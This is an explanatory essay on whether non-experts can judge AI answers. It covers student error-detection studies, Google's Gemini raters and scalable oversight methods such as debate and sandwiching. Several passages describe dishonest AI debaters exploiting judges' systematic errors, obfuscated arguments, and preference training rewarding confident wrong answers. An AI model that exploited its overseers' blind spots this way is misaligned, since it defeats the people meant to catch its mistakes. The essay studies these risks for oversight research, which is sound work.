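# Can people who lack expertise oversee AI answers? Evidence from students who rely on chatbots

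## What is oversight by people who cannot evaluate the answers?

Overseeing an AI system means examining what it produces and accepting, correcting or rejecting it. Often the person doing this is less able to answer questions on the subject than the system is. Students are in this position when they ask a chatbot about something they have not yet learned, and so are some of the workers AI companies pay to rate answers.

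Students in a first statistics course at the University of Munich sat a mock exam online and then asked for feedback, which the language model GPT-4 wrote. One question concerned a regression, a formula that predicts an outcome from other variables, and one of those variables recorded whether a household had children (1 for yes, 0 for no). Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025), in *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?*, report that GPT-4 repeatedly treated this variable as the number of children, although the platform had given it the lecturers' own solutions. The coefficient, which is the number the regression attaches to the variable, was the predicted difference between households with children and households without. GPT-4's reading turns it into a difference per child, so that a family with three children seems to differ from a childless one by three times as much. The tone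 of the feedback does not reveal the mistake, and the platform had instructed the model to use positive, motivating language. Students who asked for the explanation to find out what was right must decide whether to believe it without already knowing the answer.

Li, Song and colleagues (2025) measured this decision in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* They built a statistics chatbot, programmed it to make particular factual errors and let learners use it while working through practice problems. According to Stevens Institute of Technology's *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), the learners also had an online textbook and web search, and they could press a button under every answer to report a problem. Reporting a problem counted as rejecting the answer.

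Paid raters make much the same decision. Google's contractors employ people to compare and score the answers of its chatbot, Gemini. Varsha Bansal's *Guardian* article *How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart* (2025) includes one rater's account of two recent tasks, one in astrophysics and one in mathematics. He was told to check the answers' accuracy even though he had "no knowledge" of either subject. Raters could once skip such tasks. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* (2024), which relays a TechCrunch report, quotes the newer guideline: "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Raters were to score the parts they understood and note that they lacked expertise in the field. One contractor objected that skipping was meant to pass such tasks to someone better qualified.

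The student and the rater are both *judges*, meaning people or models that decide whether an AI system's answer is right or good. Both are also *non-experts*, meaning judges who could not answer the question reliably without help. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, add that non-experts understand the task and want to do it well, but lack some skill or knowledge, so they can neither perform the task reliably nor, without help, oversee a model that performs it. Whether someone is a non-expert depends on the question, so an astrophysicist is a non-expert on chemotherapy.

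### Where human judgments go

A language model first learns to predict text from large collections of human writing, and at that stage it reproduces whatever they contain, including harmful and biased passages. Developers usually address this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes in four steps. First, people rank several possible outputs. Second, the developers combine the rankings where more than one person judged the same output. Third, they use the rankings to train a reward model, which can score any output. Fourth, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. A related method, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the preferences.

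Developers train on human preferences because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) therefore treats preference data as a proxy for a goal that cannot be stated exactly. The method assumes that people can often recognise a good output even if they could not define one. That is plausible for a polite email but much less so for a derivation in astrophysics. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most of the major RLHF papers do not report how far their raters agreed with one another. The reward model learns what raters preferred, so if they prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the training includes no independent check that would catch the error.

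Some ratings need no expertise. Coyne distinguishes between raters who apply the company's own policy to new cases, raters who speak for the public, and raters who give evidence about a fact. A random sample of the public is a good authority on what the public finds offensive. Raters who give evidence on whether a statement is true usually need credentials of some kind, such as training or first-hand knowledge. Google defends its guideline with a similar distinction, since a rater without medical knowledge can still comment on the style and formatting of a medical answer. The company also says that the ratings do not directly affect its models and are used in aggregate to measure how well its systems are working. But a wrong rating still distorts that measurement. A rater who picks the better of two medical answers may also be mixing a sound opinion about layout with a guess about medicine,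 which is a reason to follow Coyne's advice and collect ratings for each dimension separately.

People also oversee AI systems that are already in use. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) defines human oversight as deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task, and it divides the work among several people. An operator watches single outputs, a domain expert reviews borderline cases, developers study the system's behaviour over time, and a compliance officer follows what operators and developers tell each other. A hospital might be able to staff such an arrangement, but most people who use a chatbot have no one else to check its answers. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the burden currently falls almost entirely on users, and that guidelines and on-screen messages urge them to "double-check" but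 give them almost no means of doing so.

### When the system passes the judge

A company can hire specialists to rate answers, which costs more but works as long as they know more than the model. In some fields, it is no longer clear that they do. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts re-examined the marking of graduate-level physics questions that other experts had written. A model's answer had been marked wrong on 98 questions. The experts attributed 86 of these rejections to errors in the benchmark, 4 to the grader and 8 to the model. Anyone who trusted the answer key would have rejected many correct answers. *TheoPhysEval* (2026), which tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research-level problems, concludes that the best agents can accurately carry out the concrete calculations that theoretical physics requires. Very few people could check such a calculation quickly,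 and for most purposes everyone else is in the same position as a student relying on a chatbot.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) calls the result a potential "dependency trap". AI help is most valuable where expert judgment is scarce or unreliable, but being confident that the help is sound requires human judgment in those same areas.

*Scalable oversight* refers to methods meant to let a weaker judge reliably supervise a stronger AI system. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Amodei and colleagues used the term in 2016 for the problem of making good use of limited human attention, while Bowman and colleagues used it in 2022 for the supervision of systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. Adding staff would ease a shortage of attention but would do little about a lack of competence, which is the harder problem. The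 weaker judge can also be a smaller model, since *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes the evaluator as human "or otherwise weak".

Researchers have proposed several methods for this kind of oversight. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge. Researchers test these methods by sandwiching, in which non-experts supervise a model and experts then mark the result. *Comprehension Audits* found no documented case of a leading AI company using methods of this kind in production. Judges today mostly work with the answer, a time limit and what they already know.

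### Three ways to judge an answer

The surest way to judge an answer is to solve the problem independently and compare the results. Non-experts, by definition, cannot do this reliably. A student who could already interpret the regression would not have needed the explanation. Competent people may also be unable to do it if time is short. One of Bansal's raters had 30 minutes per task, and later 15, to read, fact-check and score responses of about 500 words each.

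Checking the steps of an answer requires less expertise than evaluating the answer itself. Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, gives an example that shows how much less. A student asks an AI system why a dropped ball bounces back a little lower each time. A correct answer would be that some of the energy of motion turns into heat and sound as the ball deforms against the floor. A plainly wrong answer would be that each bounce uses up some energy. A student who knows that energy is conserved can reject this immediately because it doesn't explain where the energy goes. Now suppose the system cites the work-energy theorem, notes that gravity does negative work on the ball as it rises, and concludes that a little kinetic energy is lost on each ascent. The theorem is real, and gravity does do negative work, −*mgh*, on a ball of mass *m* rising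 a height *h*. But gravity does +*mgh* of work as the ball falls the same distance, so the two cancel and gravity cannot explain the lower bounce. To see that, the student needs to know one more piece of physics and think of applying it.

A judge can check an answer without being able to produce it if they hold the particular beliefs that the error would contradict. Kubsch calls for "anchors, not answers". A student with a false anchor, such as the belief that energy just gets consumed, will accept the plainly wrong answer and may distrust the correct one.

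How much of this a novice can do depends on the error. The mistake about children in the household contradicts the exam question, which defines the variable, so a student who reread the question could catch it with very little knowledge of statistics. In another case from Munich, the feedback displayed one formula for the chi-square statistic, a measure of association between two variables, and then explained a different but also valid method of calculating it. A careful beginner might notice the mismatch, but might just as easily blame his or her own confusion. Herklotz and colleagues similarly distinguish errors that mostly irritate students, such as the refusal to accept 0.30 euros where the model solution had 30 cents, from convincingly worded errors that teach students a wrong concept without their noticing. *Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered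 Course Assistants* (2025) adds that errors are especially hard to detect for learners who are already confused, who also have the most reason to ask for help.

Readers can always judge an answer by outward signs, such as how fluent and confident it is, whether it cites sources, and whether others agree with it. People regularly judge one another by such signs, often sensibly. Human experts who are confidently wrong damage their reputations, so their confidence is some evidence that they are right. Kubsch argues that training on readers' preferences breaks this connection, because it rewards sounding trustworthy whether or not the content is right. Citations help only readers who look them up, since an invented reference looks just like a real one. Readers who open the source and compare it with the claim are checking steps again.

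Agreement is the most promising of these signs. If three judges decide independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or about 65%, and adding more judges raises the figure. If each is right only 40% of the time, as may happen when a wrong answer is more persuasive than the right one, the majority is right about 35% of the time, and adding more judges lowers the figure. The judges also have to be independent. When two of Google's raters disagreed, they met to settle the difference, and by one rater's account the more domineering of the two bullied the other into changing the score. Agreement reached this way is weak evidence that the answer is right. People who ask a second chatbot still have to decide whether to accept its verdict.

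### What education research can measure

A non-expert judge can therefore check some of an answer's steps and can see all the other signs of whether it is right, though these may be unreliable. Education researchers have been measuring three quantities that help show how well people judge answers under these conditions. The most direct is error detection, the share of wrong answers that a judge rejects or reports. It must be considered alongside the number of right answers the judge rejects, because a student who reported every answer would catch every error but be useless as an overseer.

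Calibration is the match between stated confidence and accuracy. About 80% of the judgments a well-calibrated person makes with 80% confidence are right. A person who misses errors but knows when they cannot judge a case can still hand it to someone else. Google's instruction that raters rate the parts they understand and flag the rest depends entirely on this ability.

The remaining quantity is unaided performance over time, meaning how well a person does on tests without AI as the months pass. It matters because judges rely on their own knowledge to check the steps of an answer. A student who accepts an error then checks later answers against knowledge that includes it. Mitchell and colleagues argue that long use of AI systems also weakens the abilities that oversight requires. If they are right, a judge who is adequate in the first month may no longer be adequate by the twelfth.

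Students are a useful comparison for people who oversee AI because they depend on systems more knowledgeable than they are. Researchers also know the right answers in the subjects students are working on, so they can count the errors students miss. The comparison is limited because students are there to learn, mostly work alone, and encounter errors that are not deliberately hidden from them.

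## What do scalable oversight proposals assume about a weaker judge?

Scalable oversight proposals change the judge's task without adding to the judge's knowledge. AI systems break up a question the judge cannot answer, or argue about it, until the judge can decide what remains. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) explains why this might be necessary by sorting tasks according to what people can do. People can perform some tasks themselves, so they can train a system by demonstration. They cannot perform others but can still judge the result, such as a backflip by a robot with an unfamiliar body. On the hardest tasks, they cannot judge the result either, because they do not understand it or because its flaw is too subtle. A second AI system could point out flaws, but it might report some that are not real, and then someone would have to point that out too.

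### Critiques and assistants

Saunders and colleagues (2022) trained language models to write critiques of answers, which people could read before judging the answers. Suppose a student in the Munich statistics course had received GPT-4's feedback along with a critique pointing out that the feedback contradicts the exam question's definition of the variable. The student would only have to decide whether the objection was true and whether it affected the result, rather than search for the error. But a critic can miss an error or object convincingly to a correct answer, so the student still has to judge whether an objection is sound.

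Leike and colleagues (2018) proposed *recursive reward modelling*, which repeats this arrangement on increasingly difficult tasks. People first train assistants on tasks they can judge alone. The assistants then help them judge a harder task, and those judgments train a more capable system, which helps with the next task. One example is a system that writes novels. Reading every draft would take far too long, so one assistant summarises the plot, another checks the grammar and another tracks character development, and the person scores the novel from their reports. Bowman and colleagues describe the method as alternating between supervising the main model with help from a critique assistant and supervising the assistant in the same way. The method therefore assumes that people can judge the assistants correctly. If a person has rewarded an assistant for summaries that make every plot sound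 coherent, incoherent novels will get high scores, and the mistake will carry over into whatever the novel-writing system later helps to judge.

### A debate about an unfamiliar proof

In *debate*, two AI systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and that system wins while the other loses. Irving and colleagues base the method on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, both systems do best by telling the truth, and they may even give the same answer.

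Suppose the question is whether a proof thousands of pages long is correct, and the judge has never studied that branch of mathematics. Alice, one of the two systems, says that the proof is wrong and that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. Bob replies that the lemma follows trivially from an earlier theorem and a definition. The judge can make nothing of either remark, so the debate continues until Alice and Bob disagree about a single inference. Both accept three statements:

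- The free functor from sets to groups is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor.
- Forgetful functors are unique.
- Left adjoints are unique.

Bob concludes that the free functor is unique, and Alice denies it. The judge does not know what a functor is, but can see that the only left adjoint of the only forgetful functor must be unique, so Bob wins. Alice cannot dispute another lemma instead, because she said at the start that this was the first mistake.

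The judge has decided only whether one sentence follows from three others, and has to take the three on trust because neither debater disputed them. A mathematician would want to qualify them, since left adjoints are unique only up to isomorphism, which means two of them can differ in ways that rarely matter. The judge would not notice that this qualification is missing. Debaters can exploit this kind of imprecision. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, says on its Alignment Project page that when people acted as debaters in earlier OpenAI studies, malicious ones could win by using ambiguous language. Irving and colleagues expected the example to leave readers uneasy. They ask whether people are good at checking statements full of words they do not understand, and whether people could follow a debate of 100 statements if they could hold only three in mind at a time.

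A debate can be short because it follows one line of argument and ignores the rest. For example, suppose Alice and Bob debate how many prime numbers there are below 2³⁰ (about a billion). Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, Bob chooses again, and after about 30 rounds they disagree about one number. Apart from adding and subtracting, the judge only has to check whether that number is prime.

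Irving and colleagues generalize this by modelling the judge as a function *H* that returns 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". Without help, the judge can settle a question *q* only if *H(q)* gives the right answer. If an AI system may present a supporting statement *x*, the judge can settle questions of the form "there is an *x* such that *H(q, x)* = 1". If an opponent may reply with *y*, the form becomes "there is an *x* such that for every *y*, *H(q, x, y)* = 1", so Alice wins only if she has a statement that survives every possible reply. If the number of rounds can grow as a power of the question's length, debate can settle every problem in the class PSPACE, which contains the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if solving them would take an astronomically long time. The result requires that the debaters play perfectly and that the judge is always right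 about the final step. Irving and colleagues present it as an analogy and do not expect real systems to achieve it.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) studies how much work debate requires of a human judge. Having the judge examine less reduces the work of oversight, but makes the outcome depend more on each judgment. A whole debate may depend on one small decision, and a mistake there can reverse the verdict.

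### Consultancy and sandwiching

Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, which *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) established as a baseline. In consultancy, one AI system argues for one answer, which may be wrong, and the judge questions it before deciding whether to believe it. A student using a chatbot is in a similar position, although a consultant may be instructed to defend a false answer. The main difficulty, according to *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), is that a judge who asks for contrary evidence and gets none cannot tell whether none exists or the consultant is hiding it. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to present any contrary evidence.

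Researchers can test such methods by sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021 and Bowman and colleagues adopted. They choose a task on which a model knows more than the non-experts but less than the experts. For example, people without medical training might try to make a language model give only sound medical advice. The model was trained on a great deal of research, but also on debunked studies and uninformed posts. The participants are not allowed to consult clinicians or the medical literature. They could ask the same question in many ways and accept only consistent answers, although a model can be consistently wrong. When the participants believe they have succeeded, clinicians examine the advice. The researchers then revise the method and try again.

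Researchers want a method that works on the first attempt without experts to point out mistakes, because nobody could grade the work of a system that surpassed every expert. Sandwiching cannot test that case directly. It can show that a method works where experts or answer keys exist, but researchers then have to argue that it would also work without them.

### Five assumptions about the judge

These designs give the human judge different tasks, but they share assumptions about the judge. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026) argue that human judgments enter every stage of training and that researchers have hardly examined the cognitive and social properties of those judgments. Five assumptions matter most here.

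1. The judge tells right from wrong better than chance. The judge does not need this ability for the original question, only for the smaller one that the method produces. Irving and colleagues infer from their formal result that there is some level of judging ability above which only the debaters' own ability limits what debate can do. They leave open whether people reach it.

2. The judge knows when to doubt. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and shows that the admission is justified. They consider honest ignorance acceptable and successful lies potentially disastrous. It may even be enough to know which questions people cannot judge with confidence, since developers could then exclude them. All of this requires judges whose confidence falls when their accuracy does.

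3. The judge's skill does not fall with use. The formal models do not state this assumption, but it follows from their treatment of the judge as a fixed function, which is no worse at answering after a year of relying on AI systems. Irving and colleagues consider only change in the other direction, suggesting that judges may improve with practice.

4. Assistance improves the judge. A critique or a debate gives the judge more to read, and some of it may be false. To help, it has to correct more wrong judgments than it causes. If it makes judges more confident without making them more accurate, it also weakens their ability to know when to doubt.

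5. The judge's errors are not systematic and exploitable. A *systematic error* is one that many judges share, so that it does not cancel out when their judgments are pooled. It is exploitable if an AI system can find it and profit from it. In the debates that Michael and colleagues studied, for instance, some dishonest debaters won by playing to a false intuition of the judge.

The fifth assumption is the most demanding, because it can fail even when judges are right most of the time. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) suggests it may fail because correcting the mistakes people notice and rewarding whatever they approve of leaves mostly the mistakes they are least likely to catch.

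### Pooling judgments

Taking a majority vote among several weak judges can improve accuracy, but it can also reduce it, as the earlier example with three judges showed. With five independent judges, the majority is right about 68% of the time if each judge is right 60% of the time, but only about 32% of the time if a shared misconception lowers each judge's accuracy to 40%.

An average can hide the problem. Suppose judges are right 70% of the time on four questions out of five and 20% of the time on the fifth, where a misconception misleads them. A majority vote of five judges is right about 84% of the time on the ordinary questions but only about 6% of the time on the misleading ones. Overall accuracy still rises from 60% to 68%, so someone who looked only at the average would conclude that pooling had helped. A debater who could choose the questions would choose the misleading ones and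 win almost every time.

Adding judges also helps little when they make the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured how much errors overlap in panels of AI judges, using a correlation that is 0 when errors are independent and 1 when all the judges err together. In panels that used a single model, the correlation was between 0.94 and 0.97 for one family of models and between 0.66 and 0.71 for another. Panels that mixed families also did worse than independent judges would have. In the paper's statistical model, even at a correlation of 0.5, five judges who are each right 60% of the time reach a correct majority only about 61% of the time.

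### The novice and two experts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman studied a similar problem that doesn't involve AI in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). Two experts disagree, and a novice who cannot evaluate their claims has to decide which to believe. Goldman identifies five kinds of evidence the novice could use.

The novice can listen to both experts' arguments. Many of the premises will be too specialised to assess, but the novice may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered. This suggests that the first expert understands the subject better, although they may just have more practice at arguing. The novice can also count how many other experts agree with each side. This count is weak evidence if those experts have simply adopted an admired teacher's opinion, because followers who would have repeated anything the teacher said provide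 no evidence beyond the teacher's own opinion.

Credentials show that other experts have judged someone competent. They help only if those experts are competent themselves, which a novice will struggle to judge. An expert's interests and biases can also be reasons for doubt, for example when a company pays for research on its own product. But an expert with a financial interest may still be right, and a whole field may share a bias that no outsider notices.

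Goldman thinks a novice's best evidence may be an expert's track record. Someone who knows no astronomy cannot check the calculation behind a predicted eclipse, but can look at the sky on the day. An expert whose predictions keep coming true deserves some trust on the next one. But the record may cover only questions whose answers eventually became obvious, and the expert may be much worse at others.

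AI debate removes most of this evidence. Irving and colleagues recommend using the same model for both debaters, so that neither is strong enough to tell lies the other cannot refute. Two copies of one model have the same credentials, the same track record and the same incentive to win. The novice can tell them apart only by their arguments, which are what a novice is least able to assess. Debate is therefore meant to make the arguments themselves easier to judge. Irving and colleagues compare it to an amateur watching two professionals play Go. The amateur cannot evaluate the moves but can read the final score, and the winner is probably the better player. A debate, however, has no rules that determine the score, so the judge has to decide it.

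### Debaters with limited ability

The PSPACE result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. In practice, an honest debater might know the right answer but lack the time to defend it. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed protocols that keep the work manageable for both the judge and the honest debater. They prove that the side arguing for the correct answer can expect the higher payoff even with limited computing time, so training two copies of a model against each other should favour correct answers. The proof requires a task that the honest debater can break down into steps, each of which the judge can check, and a system that reaches its answers by something like intuition may have no such steps.

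Barnes and Christiano described a further difficulty in 2020, now known as *obfuscated arguments*. Suppose Alice presents an argument of 1,000 steps, one of which is false. Bob has good reason to think the conclusion is wrong, but he cannot find the false step, and Alice may not know where it is either. If the judge asks Bob to point to the mistake, he has to guess, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. Since nobody can find a flaw in the argument, the judge accepts it. Contrary to the central claim of debate, a false argument like this is much harder to refute than to make.

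*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) changes Bob's task. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each one is true and does not have to say which is false. Alice then chooses a claim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. In the example, Bob can give each of the 1,000 steps a probability of 99.9%. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are true is about 37%, so Bob can doubt the conclusion without calling any particular step false. Alice can gain an advantage only by showing that one of his estimates is wrong, which she cannot do if she does not know where the flaw is.

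This works only if the argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the steps do not greatly change the probability of the conclusion. The argument with 1,000 steps is not stable. If Bob raised the probability of each step from 99.9% to 99.99%, the chance that every step was true would rise from 37% to about 90%, and no judge could tell whether 99.9% or 99.99% was correct. According to *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), the protocol returns no answer to unstable questions. That is safer than returning a wrong answer, but it leaves the judge without help on those questions, and nobody knows how many important questions are unstable.

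### Judges who make the same mistakes

Improving the debaters does not correct the judge's errors. Buhl and colleagues worry less about random errors, which repeated judgments can average out, than about systematic ones. In Irving and colleagues' own small demonstration of debate, two programs argued about which digit a hidden image showed, taking turns to reveal single pixels to an image classifier that acted as the judge. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% of the time with six that the debaters had chosen. The debaters made the judge more accurate, but they also found its weak points. Its errors on random pixels were fairly scattered, while the lies that succeeded in debate were concentrated on the digits 8 and 9. It was particularly easy to convince the judge that a 5 was an 8.

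*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *judge hacking* for AI systems learning to exploit their judges' biases. It reports that Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) showed how systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argued that diverse juries might reduce the risk. The theory leaves open practical questions such as how to weigh jurors' confidence, whether jurors should discuss the case before voting, and whether juries should mix people with AI systems.

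Another approach is to require arguments that hold up even if the judge makes some mistakes. The UK AI Security Institute's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. In the debate, Alice defends a claim and Bob tries to refute it. Bob can mark up to that fraction of questions as unreliable, and if the judge is asked one of them, he can replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win only with an argument that holds up whichever answers Bob changes.

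A judge who errs on only "a small fraction of questions" could still be wrong about every question in a debate. Suppose people answer 99% of ordinary questions correctly. Trained debaters may ask stranger questions, all of which could fall within the remaining 1%. Researchers can see which questions the debaters ask, but they still have to assume that people answer most of them correctly. One reader objected that no experiment could establish the error rate, ε, where nobody knows the right answers. The reply was that larger teams with more expertise and time can sometimes provide better answers for comparison, which gives researchers some idea of the error rate if they also know which questions to sample.

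### Choosing and training judges

Irving and colleagues also suggest that developers may be able to improve judging by giving more weight to people who judge well, changing the instructions and teaching people to judge. They are particularly concerned about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already believes. They cite research in which measures of cognitive ability and open-mindedness partly predicted how prone people were to this bias. Other research found that people scored higher on science tests when they were instructed to say what they knew rather than what they believed.

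Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, proposed studying these possibilities in debates where both the debaters and the judge are people. Researchers could look for good judges by comparing their verdicts with those of other judges, experts or people who had more time. Irving and Askell would prefer a test that does not require known answers, since the most important questions will not have any, but they would first try it on questions that do. They also ask whether practice, training in formal reasoning or group discussion makes people better judges, and whether someone who judges well in one subject also does so in another. If the skill does not transfer, a good record on familiar questions is weak evidence that someone will judge new ones well.

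Expertise in a subject may not make someone a good judge, so a company could not simply hire more astrophysicists. Selecting the judges who most often agree with the majority would also be risky, because when most people share a misconception, it would exclude the few who do not.

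## How often do learners catch a chatbot's errors?

Scalable oversight needs judges who can tell right answers from wrong ones better than chance. When researchers tested whether learners could do this with a chatbot's answers, learners caught about 15% of the errors in one experiment and 92% in another. The two groups had different levels of knowledge about the subject and did different tasks.

### Errors planted in a statistics chatbot

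Li and colleagues recruited 177 college students and adult learners to study introductory statistics with their error-prone chatbot. The participants worked in an online environment much like the course platform Coursera. They had a textbook and web search, and could consult the chatbot whenever they wanted. The researchers offered a small bonus for reporting errors and compared the results with those of a group that encountered no errors.

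On average, learners had about a 15% chance of reporting an error. According to Stevens Institute of Technology, learners who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, while the comparison group got 60% to 66% of the same problems right.

Most of the unreported errors probably went unnoticed, or raised too little doubt to change what learners did. If most learners had noticed the errors and just not reported them, they would have disregarded the false information and solved about as many problems as the comparison group, but they solved half as many or fewer. The study was a quasi-experiment, meaning that researchers did not assign people to groups fully at random. Differences between the groups may account for some of the gap, although 30 percentage points or more is a lot for them to explain.

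In surveys and interviews, some learners said they checked an answer only when it seemed to conflict with what they already knew. This works for people who know the subject, but a beginner may know nothing that the error contradicts, and so see no reason to consult a textbook or search engine. Others, especially those new to a topic, assumed the chatbot knew better because it wrote fluently and confidently. Learners who trusted it less reported its errors more often. *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) also mentions cognitive overload and a preference for short-term gains, which might lead a learner to finish the problem at hand rather than understand it.

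People with little chatbot experience and non-native English speakers were less likely to report errors. The errors hurt performance on the practice problems more among women and among learners who knew less statistics at the start. The groups that reported least were not the groups whose performance suffered most, so a learner's reports may be a poor guide to how much the errors misled them.

### Engineering students asked whether a solution was right

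In *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, Deutsch and Oca (2026) asked 38 engineering students to mark a language model's solutions as correct or incorrect. All the students had taken, or were taking, a course in mechanics or in electricity and magnetism. Each saw four multiple-choice physics questions, with the option GPT-5.1 had chosen and a short rationale. Two of the four solutions were wrong. The students were told not to use AI.

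Of the 38 students, 36 rejected the wrong mechanics solution and 34 rejected the wrong electricity and magnetism solution, for a total of 70 correct rejections out of 76 (92%). They also rejected right solutions 16 times out of 76 (21%), 4 times in mechanics and 12 times in electricity and magnetism. Since they wrongly accepted only 6 solutions but wrongly rejected 16, the students were better at rejecting wrong solutions than at accepting right ones, although one passage of the paper states the opposite.

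It is doubtful that these students were non-experts. The questions came from standard tests of basic concepts, and most people who have passed the course can attempt them and compare their answers with the model's. The 92% may therefore mostly reflect how well competent people spot errors in elementary material. The statistics learners, by contrast, were still learning the material, and even those who encountered no errors solved less than two thirds of the problems.

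Deutsch and Oca also report that students who used AI more often made fewer correct judgments (a rank correlation of −0.36). This is weak evidence about whether frequent users miss errors. The correlation covers all four judgments, and only 6 of the 22 mistakes were failures to catch an error, so frequent users may have rejected more right answers instead. The study also had only 38 students, each scored from 0 to 4. The result therefore may not conflict with the finding that people with little chatbot experience reported fewer errors.

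### Sensitivity and the threshold for rejecting

A judge can catch more errors by getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones, or by rejecting more answers overall. *Signal detection theory* separates the two. It assumes that each answer makes the judge suspicious to some degree. Suspicion averages 0 for right answers and some higher number, *d′* (pronounced "d prime"), for wrong ones. In both cases it follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The judge rejects an answer when their suspicion exceeds a threshold.

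*Sensitivity* is the distance *d′* between the two averages. When *d′* is 0, wrong answers look no more suspicious than right ones, and the judge is guessing. The threshold reflects how willing the judge is to reject an answer. A judge who becomes more cautious lowers the threshold, catching more errors but also rejecting more right answers, while *d′* stays the same.

Researchers can calculate *d′* from two shares. Let *H* be the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects and *F* the share of right answers that the judge rejects. Then

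*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

where *z* turns a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For the engineering students, *z*(0.92) is about 1.41 and *z*(0.21) is about −0.80, so *d′* is about 2.2. Their threshold was at 0.80, below the midpoint of 1.1 between the two averages, which means they leaned towards rejecting. With the threshold at the midpoint, they would have caught about 87% of the errors and rejected about 13% of the right answers.

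These figures are rough because they depend on only four questions. The value of *d′* is about 2.9 for the mechanics questions and 1.7 for the electricity and magnetism questions. One correct solution in electricity and magnetism accounted for 12 of the 16 false rejections.

Stevens's account of the statistics experiment does not give the share of right answers that learners reported as wrong, so their sensitivity can't be calculated from the 15% of errors they caught. If they also reported 15% of the right answers, they were guessing. If they reported 1% of them, *d′* was about 1.3. To match the engineering students, they would have had to report fewer than one right answer in a thousand. Two equally sensitive groups could in principle catch 15% and 92% of errors if one of them hardly ever reported an answer as wrong. But the statistics learners' poor practice scores make it unlikely that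 they were as sensitive as the engineering students.

### Maths puzzles and science lessons

School students did much worse than the engineering students. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave 36 Estonian students in their last year of school eight maths puzzles, each with a solution from ChatGPT. For four of the puzzles, the researchers chose wrong solutions that looked trustworthy at first but contained errors that a critical reader should find. The students accepted 52.1% of the wrong solutions and rejected 28.5% of the right ones, which gives a *d′* of about 0.5. The puzzles came from a competition category for pupils four or five years younger, so the maths should not have been too hard.

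Students accepted the wrong solution in 75 of 144 encounters. In the other 69, they rejected it and had to choose another answer from a list, but they chose the right one only 22 times, which is not much better than guessing. Many of them apparently doubted the solution without knowing the right answer. Only about 15% of all the encounters ended with the right answer. This matters less for a rater, who only has to reject wrong answers, than for a student doing homework, who needs the right one.

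In *The Illusion of Understanding*, Abdelghani, Murayama and colleagues (2025) studied 63 French pupils aged 14 and 15. The pupils used ChatGPT 3.5, an early version, to investigate six science problems and rated each answer they received. The researchers separately classed answers as good if they explained something and poor if they were vague, circular or isolated facts. Pupils rated 75.9% of the good answers and 71.4% of the poor ones favourably. Their average *d′*, a measure of how well they told good answers from poor ones, was 0.07, which is statistically indistinguishable from the 0 expected from guessing.

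This experiment tested whether pupils recognise poor explanations, which can be vague but true. The scoring may also have made the pupils look worse at this than they were. Pupils rated answers from 1 to 3, and the researchers counted both a 2 and a 3 as favourable. But a 2 meant that the answer gave general or incomplete information and did not fully help, which fairly describes a vague answer. These limitations do less to explain the pupils' behaviour. Only 14 of the 63 ever asked a follow-up question, although they could ask ChatGPT as many questions as they liked.

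| Study | Judges | Wrong or poor answers rejected | Right or good answers rejected | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deutsch and Oca | 38 engineering students | 92% | 21% | 2.2 |
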